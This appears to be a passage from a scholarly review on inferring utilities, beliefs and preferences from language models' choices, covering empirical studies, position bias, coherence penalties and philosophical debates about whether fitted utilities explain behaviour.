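Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones, including the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were more decisive, meaning that they chose the same option more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as preferences becoming more complete. However, an agent that is indifferent between two options also has complete preferences, so decisiveness is at best a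 rough proxy for completeness.

Transitivity also improved. The estimated probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for a model that decides every pair by tossing a coin. But cycles are most likely among outcomes of similar value, and many random triples are easier to rank than that. Almost any consistent criterion will put the kayak above the asteroid, for example. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which each outcome has seven versions that differ in one property relevant to the choice. A coherent model should prefer the better of any two versions, even when the difference is small.

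The accuracy of the fitted utilities also rose with scale. To test whether these utilities extend to lotteries, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility fitted to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the expected utility of its prizes. The average error was smaller in more capable models. It also shrank when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible candidates winning, weighted by their chances. This tests the theorem's conclusion, not its individual axioms, but it is the study's best evidence that the distances between utilities reflect more than how reliably the model chooses one option over another.

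They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, this happened more than 60 per cent of the time. The test removes the forced choice between two letters, though the model still only states what it would do. A large minority of answers went to something other than the supposed favourite. (Whether utilities carry over to what a model does on a task is a harder test.)

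The study's best-known results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln N + b for each good. Setting two curves equal gives the number of units of one good that match a unit of the other. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States matched one in Japan. Because the curve is logarithmic, small errors in utility become large errors in the rate. If a is 1 for both goods, an error of 0.7 in the difference between their b values doubles the rate. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries change with the deployment context, which is another reason not to treat an exchange rate as a fixed property of the model.

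Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others. They also placed the questions after long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions of the questions correlated strongly. But when outcomes differ widely in value, the correlation can be high even if these changes reverse many preferences between outcomes of similar value.

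### What answer position can hide

Even large models sometimes give the same letter when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 preference, and across many models this improved the fit on held-out pairs.

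But a constant "A" shows only that the difference in utility was too small to outweigh the model's bias toward the first option. Suppose the car is worth $4,000 to the model, and being listed first adds the equivalent of $1,500 to either option's value. The model will then answer "A" in both orders for any sum between $2,500 and $5,500, which matches GPT-4o's three results. The averaged data would suggest that the model is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and between the car and $5,000, yet it would pick $5,000 over $3,000 in either order. The averages would therefore violate transitivity even though the model's underlying values are consistently ordered.

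Averaging can also create coherence. In this invented example, the choices form a cycle in each order, but the averages form a ranking:

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of five models on moral choices. The researchers described pairs of wrongs, each of which violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or a form of care, and asked which was worse. They used wrongs of six degrees of severity and presented each set of pairs in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer as its first token instead of collecting repeated replies.

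In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable choice in every pair. The model gave the choice implied by the ranking at least 90 per cent probability in only eight sets. A mixture of rankings fitted 13 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking and passed the mixture test. The four rankings were nearly identical, with loyalty last in each. Gemini passed the mixture test on its average despite failing it on every separate set.

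Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral rankings are partial and unstable. However, the low pass rates should be compared with chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. The models' choices fitted a ranking in 60 per cent of sets, far more than chance would produce, and a single reversed near-tie is enough to fail a set. The changes under reordering are harder to explain away, since the moral content stayed the same.

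Averaging over the two orders gives a reasonable estimate if position only makes the model favour one letter, because the two orders then distort the choice in opposite directions. If position changes how the model ranks the options, however, the average may describe none of its actual choices. Fitting utilities to each order separately distinguishes the two cases, because both sets should give the same ranking if position only favours a letter. A better fit after averaging does not distinguish them, because it could occur in either case.

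### Reading preferences from token probabilities

Besides avoiding sampling error, token probabilities have an exact link to utility theory. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score uᵢ, called a logit, for each token i. The probability of token i is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens, where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to every logit and picking the token with the highest result. A logit therefore behaves like a utility. At a temperature of 1, if "A" has a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2, the utility gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

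Any network with this output rule satisfies this equivalence, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Within a single prompt, the logits are numbers and can always be ranked, so a model can fail to be coherent only across prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore varied the choices, offering twelve models investments with different expected returns and levels of risk, and checked six conditions.

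The models did very well on three of the conditions. They rejected options that were worse in every respect, ranked the investments transitively, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. They did worst on the two about irrelevant changes. Moving an option to another position could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The ranking usually stayed the same, except when the model was close to indifferent. This agrees with the high accuracy of fitted rankings and the weaker evidence for fitted distances.

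Buchanan and Foster also use "completeness" for the share of probability that a model gives to the labels on offer. If a model gives "A" 0.3, "B" 0.1 and other words 0.6, its completeness index is 0.4. A researcher who kept only the two labels and rescaled their probabilities would report a 75 per cent preference for A, even though the model would probably have replied with something else, perhaps a refusal. A low index reveals this problem, but a high index does not show that the model's preferences are complete, since a model can reliably answer with a letter and still have no stable ranking.

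### The effect of reasoning

A model's first token gives its answer before it has written any reasoning, and the model may choose differently if it reasons first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than those that did not. Tak and colleagues considered the models without reasoning too inconsistent to estimate utilities for, and fitted them only to Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

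Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected winnings when it reasoned without emotional prompts. Its fitted utility for money was nearly linear, and it weighted probabilities roughly as stated. By contrast, all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse in their one-token choices. The models and tasks also differed, so reasoning may not be the only cause. An explanation that cites a model's attitude to risk should still specify whether the model reasoned first.

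Reasoning can also make the axioms too easy to satisfy. When a question gives sums of money and probabilities, a model can multiply them and pick the larger product. Its choices will then satisfy all four axioms, but they may reflect arithmetic rather than a preference that would appear in choices without numbers. Questions about outcomes with no obvious price are a better test, and Tak and colleagues included some tasks with goals open to interpretation.

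### Training models to obey the axioms

These studies test trained models for coherence. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes making coherence a goal of training. He notes that choices that satisfy the axioms always fit some utility function, so a developer could penalise violations without deciding what the model should value. The developer would also need no human labels, because the model's own answers to artificial problems reveal the violations. Andrews describes three such penalties but does not train a model with them.

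One penalty, which applies to beliefs, is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked that an opponent can make by combining bets at the model's stated probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no such profit is possible. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain, an opponent can bet half a unit against each. Whatever the weather, one bet wins 0.3 and the other loses 0.2, so the penalty is 0.1.

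Another penalty applies to spending. Sydney Afriat proved that choices from different budgets fit a utility function if and only if they contain no cycle of a certain kind. Suppose a model with 10 units of money buys four apples and two pears when apples cost 2 and pears 1, but two apples and four pears when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8, so its choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which is such a cycle. The cycle disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80 per cent of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews cites a test by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which the corresponding fraction for GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-3.5 did better than people. However, each problem had only two goods, which leaves few opportunities for a violation.

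The third penalty uses a theorem of Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to test beliefs and utilities together. The model divides a budget between assets that each pay out in one state of the world. The penalty is zero if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money, with no taste for risk, explain all its purchases. A model could pass the other two tests and fail this one if it gives coherent probabilities but doesn't use them when choosing.

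Andrews counts it as a violation if a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same problem. He would also give the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist can reasonably choose differently. Otherwise, a researcher might mistake a change of role for incoherence.

As Andrews stresses, coherence does not make a model's goals good. Other training can change the goals. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to match chosen levels of risk aversion. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

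Training against these penalties would also make the tests less informative. A model that learned to spend half its budget on each good, whatever the goods were, would never violate Afriat's condition, because that rule maximises a standard utility function (the product of the two quantities). It would receive a perfect score without comparing the goods. To find out whether a trained model has learned more than such a rule, researchers would need to test it on kinds of choices that its training problems did not include.

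## What fitted beliefs and utilities explain

Suppose a fitted utility function gives the story a utility of 10 and the table a utility of 6. If the researcher calculated these utilities from the model's choices, saying that the model wrote the story "because the story has a higher utility" may only repeat that the model chose the story.

How circular the answer is depends on which choices the utilities were fitted to. If the model compared only these two tasks, the utilities only record that result. If they come from comparisons with hundreds of other tasks, they could have predicted the wrong choice here, so a correct prediction shows that the choice belongs to a pattern. It doesn't show what produced the pattern, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether a utility function is supposed to explain that.

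### Utility as a summary of choices

On the behavioural reading, common in economics, "the model prefers stories to tables" means that it chooses stories over tables, or would if it had the choice. Utilities are a convenient notation for many such facts and do not cause the choices.

*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends this reading. People choose out of habit, on impulse or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. A theory that leaves out the mental causes applies in every case, as long as the choices are consistent. Researchers have even applied it to rats and pigeons. This also helps with language models, because a researcher can fit utilities without first deciding whether a network has desires.

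The behavioural reading still allows a modest kind of explanation. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared it to explaining the terrain of England with a map. The mapmaker works only from the terrain, but the map shows how each hill relates to the others. Similarly, a ranking of 6,000 tasks shows how the choice of the story relates to millions of other possible choices, but it does not show what caused that choice.

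### Utility as a cause of choices

The mental reading treats preferences, utilities and credences as states of the agent that produce its choices. This fits folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. If someone drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes the mug contains coffee, her belief and desire cause the action and are also her reason for it. A preference cannot cause a choice if it is only another name for the choice.

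The mental reading can also explain mistakes. A person can prefer the story but still pick the table through a slip or a moment of temptation. If preference is just choice, then the person preferred the table at that moment.

Defenders of the mental reading differ on what it takes to have a preference. Functionalists such as Franz Dietrich and Christian List hold that a state is a preference if it plays the role of a desire in explaining behaviour. Others think decision theory describes a real process of deliberation, which we could also detect through introspection or brain data. For a network, the corresponding evidence would come from its activations.

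### What folk psychology requires

Thoma agrees that decision theorists can reasonably aim for folk-psychological explanations, but argues that the mental reading does not provide them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. These attitudes are about simple, general things, such as the taste of coffee.

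If someone chooses coffee on some days and tea on others, a utility function with only "coffee" and "tea" as outcomes would make her choices look inconsistent. To represent them, a decision theorist needs outcomes such as "coffee, on a day with an important meeting, with plenty of milk left and no need to hurry". The preferences in decision theory are therefore between very detailed outcomes, and citing such a preference explains little. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another and says, "I preferred it." We still don't know whether she wanted the new card because it was prettier, stronger in the game or needed to complete a set. A full description of the card wouldn't tell us which features she chose it for and which she chose it in spite of.

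General attitudes provide the explanation, and we infer them from a pattern of detailed preferences. Thoma argues that we can infer these attitudes from choices just as safely. Choices and mental preferences differ only when people act against their preferences, and in those cases the preference would not explain the action anyway.

She also doubts that people usually have detailed mental preferences. Someone half asleep who makes coffee may think only of the taste, without forming an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting". An unconscious process may have weighed the other considerations, but it could have produced the choice directly. In that case, adding a preference between the weighing and the choice would explain nothing more.

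A fitted utility for one task on Gilg and colleagues' list is like the child's answer. "The model favours creative tasks" is a better explanation, because it names a feature that many tasks share and applies to tasks outside the list. Thoma's argument from simplicity is weaker for a network than for a person, though, because researchers can look inside the network to investigate whether it computes a value for each task before choosing.

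### Different beliefs behind the same bets

The mental reading faces another problem, which is that choices do not determine beliefs and utilities. Suppose a model chooses between bets on tomorrow's weather, each of which pays x units of money if it rains and y units if it stays dry. Two explanations fit its choices:

| | Rain and dry equally likely | Dry more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
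| Utility of one unit if it rains | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Utility of one unit if it stays dry | 1 | 0.67 |
| Expected utility of the bet | 0.5x + 0.5y | 0.5x + 0.5y |

Only the product of probability and utility affects the ranking, and both explanations give the same products (0.67 stands for two-thirds). They predict the same choice on every bet but attribute different beliefs to the model. In one explanation, the model expects dry weather but values money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because it would need a taxi.

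*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) gives a general method, which replaces the original probability p(s) of each state s with another probability c(s) and multiplies the utility of every prize in that state by p(s)/c(s). c(s) must be positive wherever p(s) is. Here the factors are 0.5/0.25 = 2 for rain and 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 for dry weather.

New evidence does not distinguish the two explanations either. Suppose the model receives a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.67 under one explanation and from 0.25 to 0.4 under the other. Under both, a unit that pays out in rain is now worth twice as much as one that pays out in dry weather, so the two explanations still give the same rankings.

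The standard representation theorems get a unique set of probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that these theorems therefore misdescribe agents for whom a prize's worth varies by state. If a model bets on rain, it may have a high credence in rain, or the prize may be worth more to it when it rains. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the model how likely rain is, provided that its answer matches the credence it uses when betting.

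### Zynda's alternative belief function

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10.

In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.7 to Task A being a story and 0.3 to its being a legal summary. On Zynda's scale these become 7.3 and 3.7. They add up to 11, although the model is certain that the task is one or the other, and certainty is 10 on this scale. We can correct for this by changing the rule for combining belief and utility so that 1 is subtracted from each degree of belief before multiplying. With utilities of 10 for the story and 2 for the summary, Task A is worth 6.3 × 10 + 2.7 × 2 = 68.4. The table,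 which is certain and has a utility of 6, is worth 9 × 6 = 54. Both values are nine times the ordinary expected utilities, 7.6 and 6, so the model makes the same choice under either rule.

Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. One response is that only the features shared by all the representations are real. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves only the order of the beliefs from more to less likely, so we could say that someone thinks A is more likely than B but not that she thinks it is much more likely. Such differences seem to matter. People decide almost instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a politician being an alien, but they may hesitate between bets on two politicians.

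### When two representations say the same thing

Elliott argues that some of these alternatives differ only in notation, while others are real rivals. He compares beliefs to lengths. We normally measure length on a scale where the numbers for two rods add when we lay the rods end to end. But we could write a length of m metres as 10 to the power m, so a 2-metre rod gets 100 and a 3-metre rod gets 1,000. The numbers would then multiply when we lay the rods end to end, giving 100,000, which stands for 5 metres. Laws of physics that involve length would look different on this scale but would describe the same facts.

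An alternative counts as a change of notation only if one rule translates degrees of belief and another translates utilities. Each rule may depend only on the number it translates, and any combination of translated beliefs and utilities must give the same preferences as the originals. Zynda's function passes because 0.7 becomes 7.3 whatever the event, and the utilities stay the same. The weather example fails because a utility of 1 would have to become 2 in rain and 0.67 in dry weather.

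A separate attitude to risk can also produce a real rival explanation of the same choices. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 0.25 and maximises expected utility. Another gives it 0.4, but its attitude to risk turns 0.4 into a weight of 0.25 and 0.6 into a weight of 0.75. The two agents rank all bets on the weather identically. On the usual interpretation, they still have different beliefs, and only the second has a separate attitude to risk.

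This account reduces the number of rival explanations but does not determine which remaining one is true. It also assumes realism, the view that credences and utilities exist independently of preferences and help cause them. Someone who accepts the behavioural reading would treat all these representations as equivalent, since they describe the same choices.

### From representation to reality

Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation theorem assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, although he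 no longer has them.

To rule out such cases, we must assume that the fitted numbers describe the agent's real beliefs and utilities. If this is an empirical claim, it needs evidence, and the evidence about people counts against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could make the theory fit by adding a utility for feeling that one got a bargain. But if utility includes every impulse and habit, Meacham and Weisberg write, it is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". If the assumption is true by definition, it cannot be wrong, but we no longer have reason to think the numbers describe what we ordinarily call belief and desire.

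Language models may satisfy some of the axioms better than people do, as GPT-3.5 did in the budget test. That weakens the objection based on inconsistent choices, but it does not address the Holmes example, in which the choices are coherent.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts from the other end. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and uses them to work out what an agent ought to prefer. The central step is that if an agent ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then it ought to prefer A to C. Suppose a fair coin determines which task a model receives:

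| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Legal summary | Story |
| B | Legal summary | Table |
| C | Table | Legal summary |

With the earlier utilities, A is better than B because the two are equally good on heads and A is better on tails. B and C offer the same tasks with the same probabilities, so the model ought to be indifferent between them. The model should therefore prefer A to C, although C is better if the coin lands heads. Easwaran builds a larger set of preferences in this way and shows that they are consistent, whereas a representation theorem has to assume consistency at the start.

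On this approach, "it chose A because A has the higher expected utility" is not circular. But Easwaran's theory concerns what an agent should prefer. To explain what a model did, we would also need evidence of its probabilities and utilities that does not come from the choice, and evidence that the model chooses by expected utility.

### Preferences or mistakes?

The rival explanations so far have assumed that the agent chooses what is best by its own standards. If the agent can also make mistakes, many more explanations fit its behaviour. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The planner can be perfectly rational or have any kind of bias. The paper proves that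 for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even knowing what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to show what it wants.

A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Three absurd explanations fit any behavior: the agent is rational and wants to do exactly what it does, it is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite, or it wants nothing and just behaves that way. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are about as simple as any explanation that fits. The explanation we would find reasonable, in which the agent has ordinary wants and some biases, is probably more complex.

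We can say that a model values a car at $4,000 but has a bias worth $1,500 towards whichever option comes first. We could equally say that it has no bias and values choosing the first option at $1,500. Both accounts predict the same answers, so asking about more sums of money in both orders would not show which is right.

The usual reply is to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that we need "normative" assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone does not provide. For example, if we assume that the order of the options has no value in itself, any effect of the order is an error. If we assume that the model usually gets what it wants, we can reject the account on which it always wants the opposite. The Thurstonian model from the previous section already contains such an assumption, that the option with the higher utility is usually chosen.

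These assumptions are often reasonable, but different assumptions can give different utilities from the same data. Researchers should therefore state their assumptions and check whether the conclusion depends on them. Looking inside the network adds evidence, but researchers still have to decide which internal processes count as mistakes.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests judging talk of beliefs and desires by how well it predicts behaviour. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* describes Dennett's three strategies for prediction. With the physical stance, we predict what a chess computer will do from the laws of physics and the state of its circuits. With the design stance, we use its program. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win. We can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect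 it to make one of the best four or so. This takes far less work than the other two strategies.

Dennett's view lies between the behavioural and mental readings. He holds that beliefs and desires are more than a list of past choices, because they help us predict new ones, but that they need not correspond to separate parts inside the machine.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express the idea mathematically. They describe a system by the probabilities of its outputs given its earlier inputs and outputs. An observer then invents an environment that the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment, the observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to it.

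They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. If success is equally likely whatever a system does, any behaviour is optimal, even doing nothing. Most systems also have many interpretations. Without limits on memory or computation, only a deterministic system can have an interpretation under which its behaviour is the single best option. A language model that samples its replies is not deterministic, so other behaviour would always fit the same goal and beliefs equally well.

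The attributed beliefs also depend on the goal. After each observation, the observer can update them by Bayes' rule, but may also have to assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. This assumption makes sense because a system that needs only one success gains nothing after succeeding, so its later actions matter only if it has not yet succeeded. An earlier formal approach interpreted a system's internal states as beliefs and required these to change consistently over time. McGregor and colleagues report that this requirement is fairly weak and allows more than one interpretation.

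Describing a model as having goals and beliefs is therefore informative only if the description is short and predicts behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict.

### Reasons for automated decisions

Zerilli uses the intentional stance to defend simple explanations of automated decisions, such as refusing a loan or giving a prisoner a high risk score. He claims that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even if it does not describe how the network works.

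One argument is that we already accept this kind of explanation from people. If a town council bans tall buildings, we expect it to state its main considerations, such as protecting nearby parks, and we do not ask for scans of its members' brains. Brains and neural networks are both too complex for anyone to follow step by step. When a network takes over a human role, Zerilli thinks we should apply the same standard to it unless there is a special reason not to.

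He also gives two reasons that do not depend on the comparison with people. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is short enough for the person affected to understand, and it lets us predict other decisions and so check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An explanation needs both properties. A perfect simulation of the network, for example, would predict its decisions without helping anyone understand them.

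Zerilli considers a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether he will reoffend. Its "beliefs" include these facts and general rules it learned in training, such as "if the offence is serious and the person is over a certain age, the risk is high". Its "goal" is to assign a risk score. A few such rules may be enough to predict its decisions. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as an American tool that used 137. But two equally accurate models can disagree about particular prisoners, so this does not show that the two variables predict the tool's scores. If a tool turned out to give high scores to people of Hispanic heritage, that alone could support a legal challenge.

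Good prediction on ordinary cases does not show that the stated reasons produced the decision. Age and previous convictions might predict a tool's scores only because they correlate with something else the tool uses, such as address. A prisoner who appealed on the basis of those two variables would then be challenging the wrong thing. Zerilli requires predictions to hold for new inputs, and these should include altered cases, such as the same prisoner with a different address. His argument also assumes that the systems are too simple to deceive anyone, which is reasonable for a network that produces only a risk score, but not for a language model that writes its own explanations.

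### More than a redescription

A utility explanation does more than restate the model's choice if evidence other than that choice supports the beliefs and utilities in it. Take again the choice between the table, with a utility of 6, and a task described only as "a writing task", which could be a story, with a utility of 10, or a legal summary, with a utility of 2. A researcher could estimate these utilities from other choices, including lotteries between tasks. With these utilities, the model should pick the writing task only if it thinks the probability of a story is above 0.5, because at 0.5 the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as the table's.

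The researcher could then tell the model how often such tasks turn out to be stories, ask for its credence and offer the choice. If the model switches from the table to the writing task when its stated credence passes 0.5, the utilities and the credence have together predicted a choice that neither was fitted to. If it switches at 0.8, at least one part of the explanation is wrong. The model might be risk-averse in a way the utilities did not capture, or it might not act on the credence it states.

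An explanation based on fitted beliefs and utilities works only if the researcher decides in advance what counts as a mistake. Otherwise, the researcher could account for any failed prediction by adding a new preference or bias. The explanation should also name the features that give a task its utility, so that it covers tasks the model has not yet seen.

On the behavioural reading, the fitted beliefs and utilities are a tested account of how the model chooses, and nothing more is needed. On the mental reading, the utility also causes the choice, and researchers have to test that causal claim by intervening inside the network.

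## Testing a utility explanation on other behaviour

Researchers check a fitted utility function on held-out pairs of outcomes. These pairs draw on the same list of outcomes as the pairs used for fitting, with the same wording and the same two possible replies, and each outcome has usually appeared in many of the fitting pairs. High accuracy therefore shows that choices of this one kind fit a single ranking, but not that the ranking guides anything else the model does.

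The average accuracy of 0.944 in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, may also partly reflect pairs that were easy to predict. Three of their four lists described numbers of lives saved, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. Accuracy was highest (0.986) for people of different religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000. It was lowest (0.921) for government policies, which had no such numbers.

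Stronger tests change more of the situation. For the model that chose a story over a table, a researcher could reword the question or offer a poem that was not on the original list. They could also ask the model to rate the options instead of answering with a letter, or let it write the story only if it makes three tables first. The most demanding test is to observe ordinary work, where nobody asks the model to choose. Success in a test further from the original question is stronger evidence of the ranking's influence, but failure also has more possible causes.

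### Rewording and context

A rewording is a fair test only if it should leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of how models handle negation, notes that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases could reasonably mean different things. It uses closely matched sentences for which the researchers specified the correct pattern of answers in advance.

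Mazeika and colleagues' utilities held up fairly well under translation, typing errors and new labels. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests a larger change by varying the task the model is doing when it chooses. The researchers gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in a bare prompt and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. With 50 outcomes, the broad order across categories held, but rankings within categories changed, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or about four for one.

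The models also ranked 15 countries on traits such as beauty and culture. All five favoured the Global North more than their average in the bare prompt and less than their average in the video script. They may still have preferences, since a video script has a first-person speaker and the model may choose what such a speaker would choose. But in that case the bare prompt is just one context among several, and utilities fitted to it may be wrong in the others.

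Questions about concrete decisions may be less sensitive to wording than questions about values in general. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five wordings of each. Scores on a values questionnaire had a standard deviation of 9.3 per cent of their mean, compared with 2.5 per cent for decisions in described scenarios.

### New outcomes and new kinds of reply

To predict how a model will rank an outcome not on the list, the researcher needs a general rule, such as "more lives are better". This rule is easy to confirm. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, the correlation between the number of lives saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998 within a religion, species or country. A rule for predicting how a model will rank a new policy would be more informative.

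A model's rankings can stay nearly the same when the form of the reply changes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and separately to rank 36 of them in a single reply. The ranking from the pairwise choices correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or more in every model.

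Allowing neutral answers can make a bigger difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer, weak preferences dropped out, and the rest matched the forced choices in the scenarios much better. But when the scenarios allowed a neutral answer, many models consistently chose "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation between abstract values and scenario choices fell to about zero or below. A forced choice can therefore show a preference that the model wouldn't express if it had a neutral option.

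Even with forced choices, stated values may not predict actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares two models' stated rankings of values with the rankings implied by their actions in risky dilemmas. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but first when choosing what to do. The rankings based on actions were more consistent.

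One possible reason is that "privacy" is much broader than any single decision about privacy. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* raises a similar problem with personality tests. Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts only weakly, and questions about whether someone intends to perform a specific act predict it better.

### Choices with a cost

A model may express a preference when it has nothing to give up, but act against it when it conflicts with another preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested models in three games where a player's own gain can conflict with other players' gains or the state of the environment. They also gave the models 15 tests of attitudes such as concern for others and dislike of inequality. The preferences estimated from these tests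 did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to play in one game did help predict play in the others.

This description allows for mistakes as well as preferences. It includes a discount on future rounds, a chance that the player looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. Without these terms, a player that failed to plan ahead might look selfish. The inferred preferences therefore depend on which mistakes the description allows for. It is also unclear how much payoffs in a game matter to a language model.

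### Does a preferred reward improve the work?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's fitted utilities affect the quality of its ordinary work. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains: people of different religions, animal species, people of different countries, and policies. The models then wrote persuasive essays, technical incident reports and abstracts for grant proposals, and translated Chinese passages into English.

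Each request described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. The two versions were otherwise identical. Seven models, four tasks and four domains, with 75 pairs for each combination, gave 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

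The judges reached a decision on 3,865 pairs and tied on the rest. Averaged over the 28 combinations of model and task, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. No combination showed a reliable advantage. The other comparisons in the table are controls that test simpler explanations for this null result.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version (95% interval) | Explanation it counts against |
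|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | Main test |
| With or without an instruction to try hard | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | The work could not improve, or the judges could not tell |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | Only a blunt order to try harder affects quality |
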